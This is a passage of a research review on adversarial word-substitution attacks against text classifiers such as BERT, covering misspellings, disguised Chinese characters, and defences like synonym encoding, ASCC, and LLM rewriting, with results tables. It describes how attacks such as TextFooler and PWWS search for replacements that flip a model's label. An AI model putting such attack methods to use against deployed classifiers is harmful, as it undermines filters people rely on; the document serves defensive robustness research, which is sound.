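Giving a model access to the hidden letters is apparently not enough, because the model must also learn which differences between them it can ignore. Sun and colleagues added embeddings for short sequences of letters to an older type of network. One typo in an important word lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 6.4 points without the letter information. The benefit was very small, even though the typos had been chosen for their effect on BERT and so weren't the hardest test for the other networks. The character-reading network that Gao and colleagues attacked also lost much of its accuracy.

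A model can learn some misspellings without access to their letters. If people often write "recieve" where others write "receive", the two occur in the same contexts and their embeddings should become similar. In a model trained on 630 billion words, Lake and Murphy found misspellings among the nearest neighbours of "suitcase" and "umbrella", and left them out of their lists. A model can learn common misspellings this way, but not a new one that an attacker invents, because it never appeared in the training text.

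### Scrambled words and context

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied why language models can learn from text in which the order of letters is lost. They kept the first and last letters of each word and put the rest in alphabetical order. "Embedding" and every scramble of its inner letters then become "ebddeimng". But some different words also become identical, such as "form" and "from" or "except" and "expect".

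Sperduti and Moreo found that sorting only a word's inner letters rarely makes it identical to another word. This happened to 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words in a large collection of British English, or roughly 0.12%. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, the number rose to 13,904, or 1.27%, because words like "listen" and "silent" also became identical.

They then tested whether context could distinguish words that had become identical. They hid the word in its original sentence and compared the scores BERT gave to the possible originals. BERT gave the correct word the highest score in 96.58% of about 2.6 million sentences, and in 97.01% of about 36 million sentences when the candidates were words that become identical once all their letters are sorted. It correctly chose "cloud" over "could" 99.9% of the time, so it wasn't simply choosing the more common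 word. It did much worse when both words fit the sentence, choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39.1% of cases.

BERT's input in this experiment contained no scrambled words. The rest of the sentence was intact, and the researchers supplied a short list of possible answers. The result shows that context can usually determine which of two words the writer intended, once the choice has been narrowed to those two. Readers use the letters of a scrambled word to narrow the choice, but a model that receives "peorsn" as unfamiliar tokens may have no candidates to choose from.

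Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on ordinary or scrambled Wikipedia text. On a standard set of language tasks, the model trained on ordinary text averaged 0.712 and the one trained on words with sorted inner letters averaged 0.675. With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709, though the first had no extra training for comparison.

Sperduti and Moreo argue that this does not show that a network can read scrambled words as people do. Each word was scrambled the same way throughout training, so the model could learn the scrambled form from its context, like any other word, without having to connect "peorsn" with "person". They also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that how well LLMs handled a scrambled word depended more on its form than on its context, which suggests that newer models do extract some information from the letters.

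### Sound and appearance

A model's input contains less information about pronunciation than about spelling. The tokens for 拿衣服, "take clothes", don't show that the phrase is pronounced *ná yī fú*, or that this sounds like the English word "naive". A model trained only on text has to learn about sound indirectly, from rhymes, puns, dictionaries and phonetic spellings. LLMs seem to learn some of it. Xiao and colleagues cite experiments by Cai and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs formed sound-based associations for unfamiliar words.

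However, models seldom produce such associations without being asked. When Vintar and Javoršek gave people the Slovene word *resnica* ("truth"), one response was *ni plenica* ("no diaper"), because the words rhyme. The models rarely produced rhymes or wordplay, and mostly gave words related in meaning. They might have rhymed if the researchers had asked them to, so this is evidence of what a model does by default, not of everything it represents.

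Look-alike characters are harder still. To a computer, a lower-case "l" and a capital "I" are as unrelated as any other two characters, because they are similar only in how they look on a screen or page. A text-only model can't see that similarity, even if it reads letter by letter, but it can learn about it from text in which people describe it or use one character for the other.

### Where the claim holds

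The claim that DNNs lack the connection between a word and its replacement is mostly wrong for near-synonyms. Embeddings placed related words close together well before LLMs existed, and LLMs now reproduce the common human associations. The weaker claim that a fine-tuned classifier underuses the link between a common word and a rare one is still plausible. That would be a fault in how the classifier reaches its decision, and adding a list of synonyms would help only if it changed that decision.

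The claim that neural models lack this connection is much more convincing for unfamiliar misspellings and look-alike characters in models such as BERT. Tokenization removes most of the evidence a reader would use to recover the original word, and what remains depends on whether the same alteration appeared in the model's training data. "Lack" is still too strong for common misspellings, and probably for LLMs, though how well LLMs perform on altered spelling is a separate question.

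The connection is most likely to be missing in chains such as the one from 幼稚 through "naive" to "take clothes". A model would need to link a Chinese word to its English translation, and then link the sound of the English word to a similar-sounding Chinese phrase. LLMs may represent both links but not combine them unless prompted, while a small classifier trained on takeaway reviews has had little opportunity to learn either link.

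## Does adding word associations make a model more robust?

If DNNs fail because they don't connect a word with its replacement, then adding that connection should make them robust. Many researchers have in effect tested this fourth claim while trying to protect classifiers from attack. Most of their defences date from 2019 to 2024 and were built for models that are small by current standards. Several greatly raised accuracy under attack, but it is much less clear that the added associations were the reason.

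### One code for each group of synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, made classifiers treat synonyms as the same word. Their Synonym Encoding Method has five steps:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest.
2. Take the first word without a code and list its neighbours, meaning up to 10 words within a distance of 0.5 in an embedding space adjusted to keep antonyms apart.
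3. If some neighbours already have codes, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbour that still lacks one, then return to step 2 until every word has a code.
5. Replace each word in the training texts with its code, train the classifier as usual, and encode every later text the same way.

The toy classifier labelled "A superb cast lifts a dull plot" positive, with a score of +0.7, until "sterling" replaced "superb". "Superb" is the more common word in film reviews, so it becomes its own code. If "sterling" is close enough to it in the embedding space, "sterling" gets the code "superb" too. The classifier then receives "superb" whichever word the critic wrote, and the score stays at +0.7.

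This protection doesn't depend on how well the classifier understands either word. If E is the encoding, f the classifier, x the original text and x′ the altered one, then

E(x′) = E(x) implies f(E(x′)) = f(E(x))

An attack that only swaps words within a group therefore can't change the answer of any classifier.

The drawback is that each word has the same code in every context, so "sterling silver" becomes "superb silver". Unrelated words can also get the same code through a word they both resemble. If "pound" is close to "sterling" but not to "superb", the program still gives "pound" the code "superb" because "sterling" already has it, and "He lost a pound" becomes "He lost a superb".

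In *Towards Robustness against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) put every word in the same group as all its permitted replacements. Accuracy on long film reviews was then 71.3% both with and without an attack. The grouping protected the classifier from the attack but lowered its accuracy by removing many distinctions it needed.

Wang and colleagues limited the size of their groups and lost much less accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of an LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. The attack is PWWS, and accuracy under attack was measured on samples of 200 texts per task.

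| Task and model | Unaltered text, without → with encoding | Under attack, without → with encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, LSTM | 87.3% → 86.8% | 2.2% → 77.3% |
| Long film reviews, BERT | 92.3% → 89.5% | 40.7% → 89.3% |
| News topics, LSTM | 92.6% → 90.9% | 30.0% → 86.5% |
| News topics, BERT | 94.6% → 94.1% | 68.0% → 88.5% |
| Question topics, LSTM | 71.6% → 69.0% | 21.1% → 54.9% |
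| Question topics, BERT | 77.7% → 76.2% | 34.3% → 66.8% |

These gains are large, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 2.8 points. By comparison, adding adversarial examples to the training data only raised the LSTM's accuracy under attack on film reviews from 2.2% to 3.6%.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Dong and colleagues kept the words separate and trained the classifier to give the same answer for all of them. Their method, ASCC, treats a word's permitted replacements as points in the embedding space and considers the whole region between them. Any point in that region is a mixture of the words' embeddings:

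v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

Here v₁ to v_T are the embeddings of the original word and its replacements, and the weights w₁ to w_T are zero or more and add up to 1. With only "superb" and "sterling", the region is the straight line between their embeddings, and adding a third word makes it a triangle.

In each round of training, the method looks for the mixtures that most change the classifier's output. It then adjusts the classifier and the embeddings to bring the output for these mixtures closer to the output for the original text. Real text doesn't contain mixtures such as half "superb" and half "sterling", so a penalty steers the search towards mixtures close to a single word.

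Dong and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing training points. The results are for an LSTM on long film reviews. The genetic attack in the table repeatedly changes and combines altered texts, keeping the most damaging ones.

| Changes used in training | Unaltered text | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Small shifts in any direction | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
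| Any point in a box around the synonyms | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Synonyms that a quick estimate rates as most damaging | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Mixtures of synonyms (ASCC) | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

General stability helped a little, but information about where the replacement words lay helped much more. ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

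*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) had already used mixtures of this kind. According to Dong and colleagues, its method starts from random weights and then searches for a damaging mixture. They argue that this search can end far from any real word, so they added the penalty.

Another test by Dong and colleagues bears directly on the fourth claim. They froze the embeddings that ASCC had produced and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Under the genetic attack, it scored 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard embeddings. The new network had no other defence, so the difference must come from how the embeddings represented the words.

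But showing a classifier synonyms isn't enough to get this result. When Dong and colleagues trained on texts with randomly chosen replacements from the same lists, accuracy under the genetic attack was 46.0 points lower than with ASCC on film reviews and 7.8 points lower on textual entailment. Both methods gave the classifier examples of the same connections, but random replacement rarely produces the most damaging combinations in a long review, so the classifier was seldom trained on them.

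### Adding units of meaning

A less rigid approach is to give the network information about what words have in common and let it learn how to use it. Qin, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes*, did this with sememes, the smallest units of meaning. For example, "boy" consists of the sememes "human", "male" and "child", and "girl" of "human", "female" and "child". The sememes came from HowNet, a database in which linguists have used about 2,000 sememes to describe more than 100,000 Chinese and English words.

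The simplest version averages the embeddings of a word's sememes and attaches the result to the word's own embedding. The other two feed the sememes into the network's internal calculations. Qin and colleagues tested all three on textual entailment with four older networks, using a genetic attack.

The best version for each network lowered the attack success rate by only 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. For the LSTM, it fell from 65.5% to 62.9%. This weakens the fourth claim, because sememes describe shared meaning more explicitly than the other defences here do. Ordinary training does little to make a network rely on sememes, since the original words already predict most of the labels. Synonym encoding and ASCC do much better, but they also force the classifier to ignore the difference between a word and its replacement.

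### A map of sound and shape

Semantic association is most plausible as an explanation for how people read disguised spellings, and the evidence that adding it helps models is also most plausible there. Li and colleagues added a map of similar Chinese characters to a classifier. The map links characters by sound if their pronunciations, written in Latin letters, are identical or differ by one deleted letter. To link characters by shape, they trained a network on images of characters, using 10,000 examples that people had labelled, and linked each character to the 10 that looked most like it.

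Another program then gives each character a second embedding based on its position on the map, so that linked characters have similar second embeddings. The classifier combines these with its ordinary embeddings. It only has to detect that a replacement character is related to the original, not restore the original.

Li and colleagues tested the map on 2,000 messages that real users had disguised, half of them spam advertisements and half negative film comments. A BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, labelled 61.8% of the advertisements correctly on its own, 74.3% after a spelling corrector had processed them, and 89.8% with the map. On the film comments, the figures were 62.2%, 71.5% and 83.9%. The map also slightly improved the BiLSTM's accuracy on ordinary text, while the spelling corrector lowered it by making wrong corrections to legitimate messages.

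This is a fairer test than most because people wrote the disguised messages without using the researchers' map, whereas Huang and Chen's graph defence was tested on disguises drawn from its own graph. The map also helped when an attacker could query the defended classifier and adapt to it. It cut the attack success rate against the BiLSTM from about 76% to about 40% on both tasks, while the spelling corrector made little difference.

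Still, four in ten attacks succeeded, even though the attacker could change at most four words per text. The second set of embeddings gives the classifier more capacity as well as more information, and Li and colleagues didn't test a map with scrambled links, so the share of the gain that comes from the links is unknown.

### Rewriting the text first

LLMs made it practical to use a different defence, rewriting altered text before a classifier labels it. Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to do this in *Adversarial Text Purification*. They report that it raised accuracy under attack by more than 65% on average. When the TextFooler attack could choose from 50 candidate replacements per word, the rewriting raised BERT's accuracy from 2.8% to 73.5% on film reviews and from 19.4% to 81.3% on news.

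However, the prompt told GPT-3.5 the correct label, which nobody defending a real system would know, and asked for a sentence that the classifier would give that label. Without the instruction to match the label, accuracy on news was 78%, which Moraffah and colleagues take as a sign that the method works when the label is unknown. The fairest test is the prompt that simply asked for a paraphrase, because it contained no hint about the answer. It still raised accuracy by 33 points, to 52.7%, but left nearly half the stories mislabelled.

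The method can also work without recovering the original words. One story reported that an e-mail scam had targeted the head of a police "fraud squad". TextFooler replaced "fraud squad" with "hoax battalion" and the word for its head with "leiter", and the classifier changed the story's label from science to world news. GPT-3.5 rearranged the sentence but kept "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier again labelled the story science, with 98.4% confidence.

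In another story, consumer prices had fallen because a rise in energy costs had reversed. The rewritten version wrongly gave "a significant increase in energy costs" as the cause, but the classifier still correctly labelled it business. A correct label therefore doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 interpreted the altered text correctly.

These examples fit the view of Jiang and colleagues, in *Reformulation is All You Need*, that models rely too heavily on features such as style. Rewriting changes the style even when it leaves the odd words in place. Moraffah and colleagues also ran easier tests than Li and colleagues, because TextFooler had attacked only the classifier, not the rewriter. An attacker who could query both together might do better.

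### More stable sentence embeddings

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) works on whole sentences instead of individual words. It leaves BERT unchanged and trains a small network to compress BERT's sentence embeddings from 768 numbers to 128. Training pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its altered version together and pushes those of different sentences apart. It also requires the compressed embedding to retain enough information to rebuild BERT's embedding of the original sentence.

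To test the result, Heydari and colleagues replaced words with random WordNet synonyms, then compared embeddings to find the original among 3,000 sentences. When 90% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were replaced, this found the right sentence about 90% of the time with the new embeddings. The rate was about 46% with BERT's own embeddings and about 84% with those of SimCSE, an earlier method trained for sentence similarity.

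The new method helped little when fewer words were replaced. With up to about 30% of these words replaced, all the models, including unmodified BERT, found the right sentence nearly every time. Random synonyms therefore leave BERT's embedding of a sentence quite recognisable, which is further evidence that BERT already connects most synonyms.

CDAE has not yet been shown to defend against adversarial examples. Heydari and colleagues did not test a classifier or an adversarial search, and they say it is still an open question whether the extra stability helps in other tasks. The training also doesn't isolate the effect of association, because some of the altered sentences had words deleted or masked instead of replaced. Those sentences gave the network no replacement word to associate with anything, so it had to rely on the remaining words.

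### Why success does not prove the explanation

Synonym encoding might protect a classifier simply by leaving the attacker fewer useful choices. If 20 words in a text each have nine replacements, an attacker can write 10²⁰ versions of it. If the encoding leaves two possible codes for each word, the classifier can receive only 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million. Any grouping of words that covered the attacker's replacements would reduce the number of inputs this way, even if the grouped words were unrelated.

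Three different attacks on long film reviews cut BERT's accuracy to between 24.5% and 40.7% without encoding. With encoding, its accuracy was 89.3% under all three attacks, 0.2 points below its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The attacks search for replacements in different ways, so their close agreement suggests that hardly any effective replacements remained.

Encoding also removes differences in word frequency, because it replaces a rare word such as "sterling" with a common one that has many more training examples. When Wang and colleagues processed the vocabulary in random order, so that a rare word could supply the code for a group, the defence became much weaker, while accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. The order also affects which words are grouped together, so this doesn't show that frequency alone was responsible.

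Another problem is that attack and defence often use the same list of synonyms. Wang and colleagues built all the synonym sets in their comparison from the same adjusted embeddings. Dong and colleagues took their list of permitted replacements from an earlier attack. A defence that uses the attacker's list may do well without having learned anything general about words.

In *MPAT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks on texts altered by paraphrasing, by swapping words for WordNet synonyms, and by adding small shifts to the embeddings. When they tested each method separately, an LSTM's accuracy on attacked film reviews rose from 21.6% without any defence to 23.2% with the shifts, 44.5% with paraphrases and 80.3% with synonyms. One reason they give for the larger gain from synonyms is that the attacks also replace words. One of the attacks, PWWS, also uses WordNet.

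Two other results from Wang and colleagues count against the idea that a missing connection is enough to cause failure. When they replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary dictionary words, the accuracy of a simple network fell by only 2.4%. PWWS cut the same network's accuracy from 92.3% to 37.5%, even though its replacements were related to the original words. The two tests may have changed different numbers of words, but a difference this large suggests that the choice of words matters more than whether they are connected to the originals.

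The second result comes from giving BERT news stories that PWWS had altered to mislead three older networks. Ordinary BERT still labelled 90.5% to 93.0% of them correctly. Encoding didn't help, since BERT scored 90.5% with it in all three cases. If BERT generally lacked the connections between synonyms, these stories should have misled it too. Its failures seem to depend on particular words that a search finds by testing BERT itself.

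A defence that makes a classifier ignore every word replacement these attacks produce will sometimes hide a real change in meaning, since human raters rejected most of those replacements. A classifier that treats "funny" and "laughable" as the same word is harder to attack, but it misses a distinction that a reader would notice. Accuracy on unaltered text may not reveal this loss if few labels in the test set depend on that distinction.

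### The random-group control

An experiment with random groups could separate association from these other effects. It would compare three versions of the same classifier: one without encoding, one with groups of real synonyms and one with random groups. The random groups would match the real ones in size and word frequency. For example, "superb" might share a code with an equally rare but unrelated word instead of "sterling".

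Attacking all three with only the synonyms used to build the real groups would not be enough. The real groups would do best almost automatically, because many replacements would leave the classifier's input unchanged. Random groups would do best for the same reason against an attacker who only swapped words within them, so neither result would be evidence about the effect of meaning.

The attack should therefore use replacements from a different source, such as synonyms that some people have suggested and others have judged to preserve the meaning. The experimenters would also need to give each attack the same number of replacements that change the codes. Otherwise, one classifier might do better only because its attacker had fewer options. Since random groups would probably lower accuracy on ordinary text, the attack success rate would be a fairer measure than accuracy under attack.

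If association matters, real groups should still protect the classifier better than random ones. For instance, a classifier that had learned from the whole group containing "superb" might more accurately classify text containing a new word of praise. If real and random groups did equally well, and both did better than no encoding, the likelier explanation would be fewer choices or more even word frequencies.

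Some existing results are weak evidence that meaning plays a part. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was highest with a distance limit of 0.5 and fell when they raised the limit, even though a higher limit makes larger groups, which should leave an attacker fewer choices. They attribute the fall to groups that began to include words with different meanings. But it could mean only that such groups remove information the classifier needs, whether or not it is under attack.

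Fewer tests use a new source of replacements. Zhang and colleagues also attacked their networks with BERT-Attack, which takes replacements from BERT instead of WordNet. Their full training raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews under this attack from 11.2% to 79.6%. This is weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar replacements than it appears, because some of the other results are puzzling. One defended network scored 88.1% on texts altered by PWWS and only 85.2% on the unaltered versions. Searching for replacements that fool that network should not have raised its accuracy, so the altered texts may have been made to fool a different network.

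Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report a random-group control. Qin and colleagues came closest, replacing each word's sememes with the same number of meaningless labels, drawn at random from a set of the same size. In another version, they used the word's WordNet synonyms instead. With the simplest way of adding the information, an LSTM scored 81.7% on textual entailment with sememes, 81.0% with nothing added, 80.8% with meaningless labels and 80.2% with synonyms. Synonyms did no better than random labels here, but they did better in the LSTM's two more elaborate versions. Qin and colleagues made this comparison only on unaltered text, so it doesn't show whether random labels would have reduced the attack success rate as much as sememes did.

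## What else could explain the gap between readers and models?

Several defences make classifiers more robust without teaching them which words go together, so the failures may have causes other than a missing association. A replacement may form a word sequence that is rare in the model's training data. It may also act as a misleading cue to the label, or move the model's representation of the text into a region with few training examples. The gap may also come partly from how researchers choose the texts. These possible causes add to two that already account for some failures, which are replacements that change the meaning and tokens that hide the spelling.

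### Rare word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. "A superb cast" contains three 1-grams (the single words), two 2-grams ("a superb" and "superb cast") and one 3-gram. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, counted how often each n-gram of a text occurs in the classifier's training texts, and took the average:

Φₙ(x) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_m)] / m

Here x is the text, g₁ to g_m are its n-grams, and φ is the number of times each occurs in the training texts. A replacement lowers the n-gram frequency if it reduces Φₙ.

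In one of their examples, a critic doubts that "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread", and the attack changes "impressed" to "stunning". "Stunning" is more common, with 22 occurrences against 6, so the average 1-gram frequency of the 16-word sentence rises by 1. But the two 2-grams containing "impressed" occurred once and four times, while the two containing "stunning" never occurred, so the average over the sentence's 15 2-grams falls by 1/3. A model could have learned a good deal about "stunning" from training data that never contained "be stunning by". The phrase is also ungrammatical, so a rare sequence sometimes just reflects a bad replacement.

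Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, on BERT and two older networks that classified film reviews or news. The table gives the share of adversarial examples in which the average frequency fell, stayed the same or rose.

| Length of sequence | Fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 91.27% | 0.75% | 7.98% |
| Two words | 93.51% | 2.58% | 3.92% |
| Three words | 87.29% | 10.55% | 2.17% |
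| Four words | 72.56% | 26.24% | 1.21% |

Longer sequences kept the same frequency more often because neither the old nor the new sequence occurred in the training texts, which explained 97% of unchanged cases.

These percentages lack a baseline, because Lu and colleagues don't report how often a randomly chosen replacement lowers the word frequency. Writers tend to use common words, so most synonyms will be rarer than the word they replace, whether or not they mislead a model. If random replacements lowered the frequency 85% of the time, a figure of 91% for successful attacks would be weak evidence that rarer words mislead models.

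Another of their tests is better evidence because the replacements weren't chosen for their effect on a model. They made two altered versions of each long film review, using random replacements that were rarer than the original words in one version and more common in the other. A simple network was about as confident of the right label on the versions with more common words as on the originals, but less confident on those with rarer words, so rarity itself seems to do some harm.

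Lu and colleagues also adapted Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, a defence that trains a classifier on mixtures of synonyms. They steered the mixtures towards the rarest words or word pairs instead of those that did the most damage. On film reviews, average accuracy under attack rose from 10.7% to 69.3% with the rarest word pairs and to 68.2% with the most damaging words. On news, it rose from 59.1% to 85.5% and 86.1% respectively. Frequency is evidently a good guide to a model's weak points. But both versions also train the classifier on groups of synonyms, so the gain could come from added associations.

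The same ambiguity affects an earlier method from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), which looks for attacks by replacing each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning. Each replacement both removes a rare word and supplies an association, so the method can't separate the two effects.

Rarity also doesn't easily explain BERT's failures, because BERT was pretrained on far more text than the task's own training set contains. A word pair that never occurs in the film reviews may be common in the pretraining text. About 4% of the adversarial examples made the word pairs more frequent, which Lu and colleagues say they can't fully explain.

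One could test whether rarity or a missing association causes the errors by comparing a common and a rare replacement that are equally close to the original word in the model's embeddings. The rare one should cause more errors if rarity is the problem, but both should cause equally many if the model fails only when it lacks the association. The test should match the words by the model's embeddings rather than by people's judgments of meaning, because the model may have learned the association only for the common word.

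### Misleading cues to the label

A model can also fail on a familiar replacement word that it correctly associates with the original. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, including features that a reader would ignore. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of professional film critics, who may use more jargon than other reviewers and also give harsher verdicts. Jargon then predicts a negative review, although it doesn't make a review negative.

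Suppose critics who write "ensemble" instead of "cast" tend to dislike films, and the toy classifier has therefore given "ensemble" a weight of −0.9. "A superb ensemble lifts a dull plot" scores −0.3, so the classifier's answer changes to negative. Teaching the classifier that the two words are synonyms wouldn't help unless it also changed this weight.

Zhao and colleagues describe the problem in terms of cause and effect. Something about the writer, such as being a professional critic, influences both the style of the text and the label. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given text x, which includes whatever the style reveals about the writer. They want it to learn this instead:

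p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn

The left-hand side is the probability of the label if someone had set the text without regard to who would normally write it. The right-hand side averages over n (the style and similar influences), weighting each value by how often it occurs overall, so jargon no longer counts as evidence about the critic's opinion.

Their method, CISS, converts a text into an embedding, adds random noise to it many times and outputs the label that comes up most often. The noise is supposed to represent variation in style. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a method labels correctly and whose label, with 99.9% confidence, no permitted combination of word replacements can change. CISS reached a certified accuracy of 90.58% on business reviews and 76.45% on long film reviews, compared with 83.81% and 69.20% for the best earlier methods they tested. In an actual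 attack on the film reviews, ordinary BERT scored 5.68% and CISS scored 78.29%.

The defence performed well, but these results are weak evidence for the causal account. CISS's training also pulls together the embeddings of a text's permitted variants, so it gives the classifier connections between words as well as noise. Random noise isn't the same as style, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether jargon caused any of BERT's errors. They attribute people's robustness to causal reasoning but didn't test readers.

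*Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids the first of these problems because it uses no list of synonyms. Zheng and colleagues compared BERT's representations of the same sentences before and after an attack. The representations of unaltered text varied mainly along a few directions, and the attack's changes varied along a few mostly different ones. They then added a small layer that keeps the directions along which unaltered text mainly varies and discards the rest. The layer worked best when it kept between five and ten directions.

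The full defence also trains the classifier on small shifts in the embeddings. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler with and without this extra training.

| Task | No defence | Discarding directions only | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 5.3% | 45.5% | 78.6% |
| News topics | 14.7% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Short film reviews | 6.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |

A classifier can thus become much more robust by losing information, without learning anything new about which words are synonyms. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that missing associations were the main problem. The defence helped less on one textual entailment task, where accuracy rose only from 7.7% to 21.6%.

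But Zheng and colleagues didn't examine what the discarded directions represent. They rely on earlier research for the idea that attackers exploit features that predict the label but are easy to disturb, and they don't show that those features mean little to people. The Olympic cycling story in Zhu and colleagues' tests is a clearer example, because its replacements seem to have shifted BERT's prediction towards science.

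A simple experiment would distinguish misleading cues from missing associations. The experimenter would add a suspected cue to a review without replacing any words, for example by mentioning that the film has an ensemble. If the model's answer changed but readers agreed that the review's opinion hadn't, a missing association could not be the reason, because there would be no replacement word for the model to connect with anything.

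### Representations unlike those of natural text

A BERT classifier condenses the whole text into one embedding, a list of 768 numbers, before choosing a label. Most such lists don't correspond to any text that people write. Researchers call the region that natural texts occupy a manifold, meaning a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like the two-dimensional surface of the Earth in three-dimensional space. According to the off-manifold explanation, an adversarial example has an embedding outside this region, where training has done little to make the classifier's answers sensible.

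Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested this by training a network to generate embeddings like those of natural text. For the embedding t of any new text, they looked for the most similar generated embedding t̂ and measured the distance between them:

d(t) = |t − t̂|

They did this for long film reviews, for adversarial examples that BERT-Attack made from them, and for versions in which random synonyms replaced the same share of words. Only the adversarial examples were clearly further from the generated embeddings than the originals were. The pattern was the same for BERT and two related networks, RoBERTa and XLNet.

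The result for random synonyms is also evidence against the idea that models generally fail because they lack semantic associations. If these networks didn't connect most words with their synonyms, replacing words with random synonyms should have displaced the embeddings too.

However, the search itself could explain why the adversarial examples lie far from natural texts. An attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. If the embeddings of positive and negative reviews form separate clusters, a text whose classification has only just changed will often lie in the gap between them. Few natural texts have embeddings there, so the text would look unnatural whatever had caused the error. Ruling this out would require comparing the adversarial examples with natural reviews about which the classifier is equally unsure.

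Nguyen and Luu also built a defence that replaces a text's embedding with t̂ before the classifier labels it. When they used a generator that can't leave gaps between clusters, accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3% for BERT and from 51.6% to 2.9% for RoBERTa. This fits the suspicion that many adversarial examples lie in the gaps.

The next table compares their defence with two that use synonyms. ASCC trains on mixtures of synonyms. SAFER makes many versions of the text by swapping in random synonyms, then combines the classifier's answers to them. The figures are accuracy under the TextFooler attack, which could change at most 10% of the words in a review and 30% in a news item.

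| Model and task | No defence | ASCC | SAFER | Nguyen and Luu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, long film reviews | 2.3% | 12.4% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| BERT, news topics | 27.9% | 31.4% | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews | 1.0% | 13.5% | 47.1% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 34.5% | 41.0% | 41.9% | 54.0% |

In all four cases, their defence did best and changed accuracy on unaltered text by no more than 0.1 points, although it contains no information about synonyms. A different synonym-based defence beat it on film reviews with XLNet. Part of the gain may also come from randomness. The program draws its candidates for t̂ at random, so the same text can get slightly different scores each time, which makes it harder to search for replacements that work.

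The off-manifold explanation predicts that a model can fail on a text even if nobody has replaced any of its words. For example, a film review written as a recipe might have a very unusual embedding, and a classifier should make more errors on such texts the further their embeddings are from those of ordinary reviews. The missing-association explanation doesn't predict this pattern if the words are familiar.

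### Searched and random changes

An attacker tries hundreds of replacements on a model and keeps a version of the text that makes it fail. Researchers then show that version to readers, but nobody has searched for a version that makes readers fail. This difference could produce a large gap even if readers and models were equally likely to misunderstand randomly altered text.

Suppose a review has 1,000 altered versions and each independently has a 0.5% chance of causing an error. A model that receives one version at random will answer correctly 99.5% of the time. A search through all 1,000 will find at least one error with a probability of

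1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. The same model looks almost perfect in the first test and almost helpless in the second.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. Versions of the same review share most of their words, so errors will tend to cluster, with many on some reviews and none on others. In the extreme case, the model would fail on every version of 0.5% of the reviews and on no version of the rest, so the search would succeed on only 0.5% of reviews.

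A real search also chooses its candidates better than a blind one does. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, TextFooler made about 700 queries per long film review and 90 per short one when it attacked ordinary BERT. If each of 90 blind attempts had a 0.5% chance of causing an error, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 36%. TextFooler succeeded on more than 90% of the short reviews that BERT had classified correctly. It must have benefited from choosing words by their effect, from a higher error rate on short texts, or both.

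Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, asked why a few chosen word replacements easily fool BERT even though it handles the noise in real text well. Their search could change up to a quarter of the words in a text, with up to five synonyms to choose from for each word. It found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the long film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, changing an average of 4.5 words.

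They then took 1,000 reviews, made 5,000 random versions of each under the same rules, and estimated

PR = number of versions classified correctly / number of permitted versions

PR was above 0.9 for 90.66% of the reviews. Most reviews therefore had at least one damaging version, but damaging versions were usually a small minority. The 1,000-candidate example has the same pattern, though the real error rate may be higher than 0.5%, since one random version in ten still fails at a PR of 0.9.

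For 200 texts per task, Yang and colleagues also checked every permitted version with only a few words changed. The table shows how often at least one of these versions made BERT fail. They did not finish the last check for long reviews because it would have taken too long.

| Task | One word | Up to two words | Up to three words | Up to four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20.0% | 40.0% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
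| Long film reviews | 12.7% | 25.9% | 38.5% | not tested |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 71.4% | 88.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Replacing one word was enough to change the model's answer in most of the entailment examples. The altered sentence has only about eight words, so replacing one can easily change whether it follows from the first sentence. Yang and colleagues didn't ask people whether the replacements preserved the meaning, so some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable answers.

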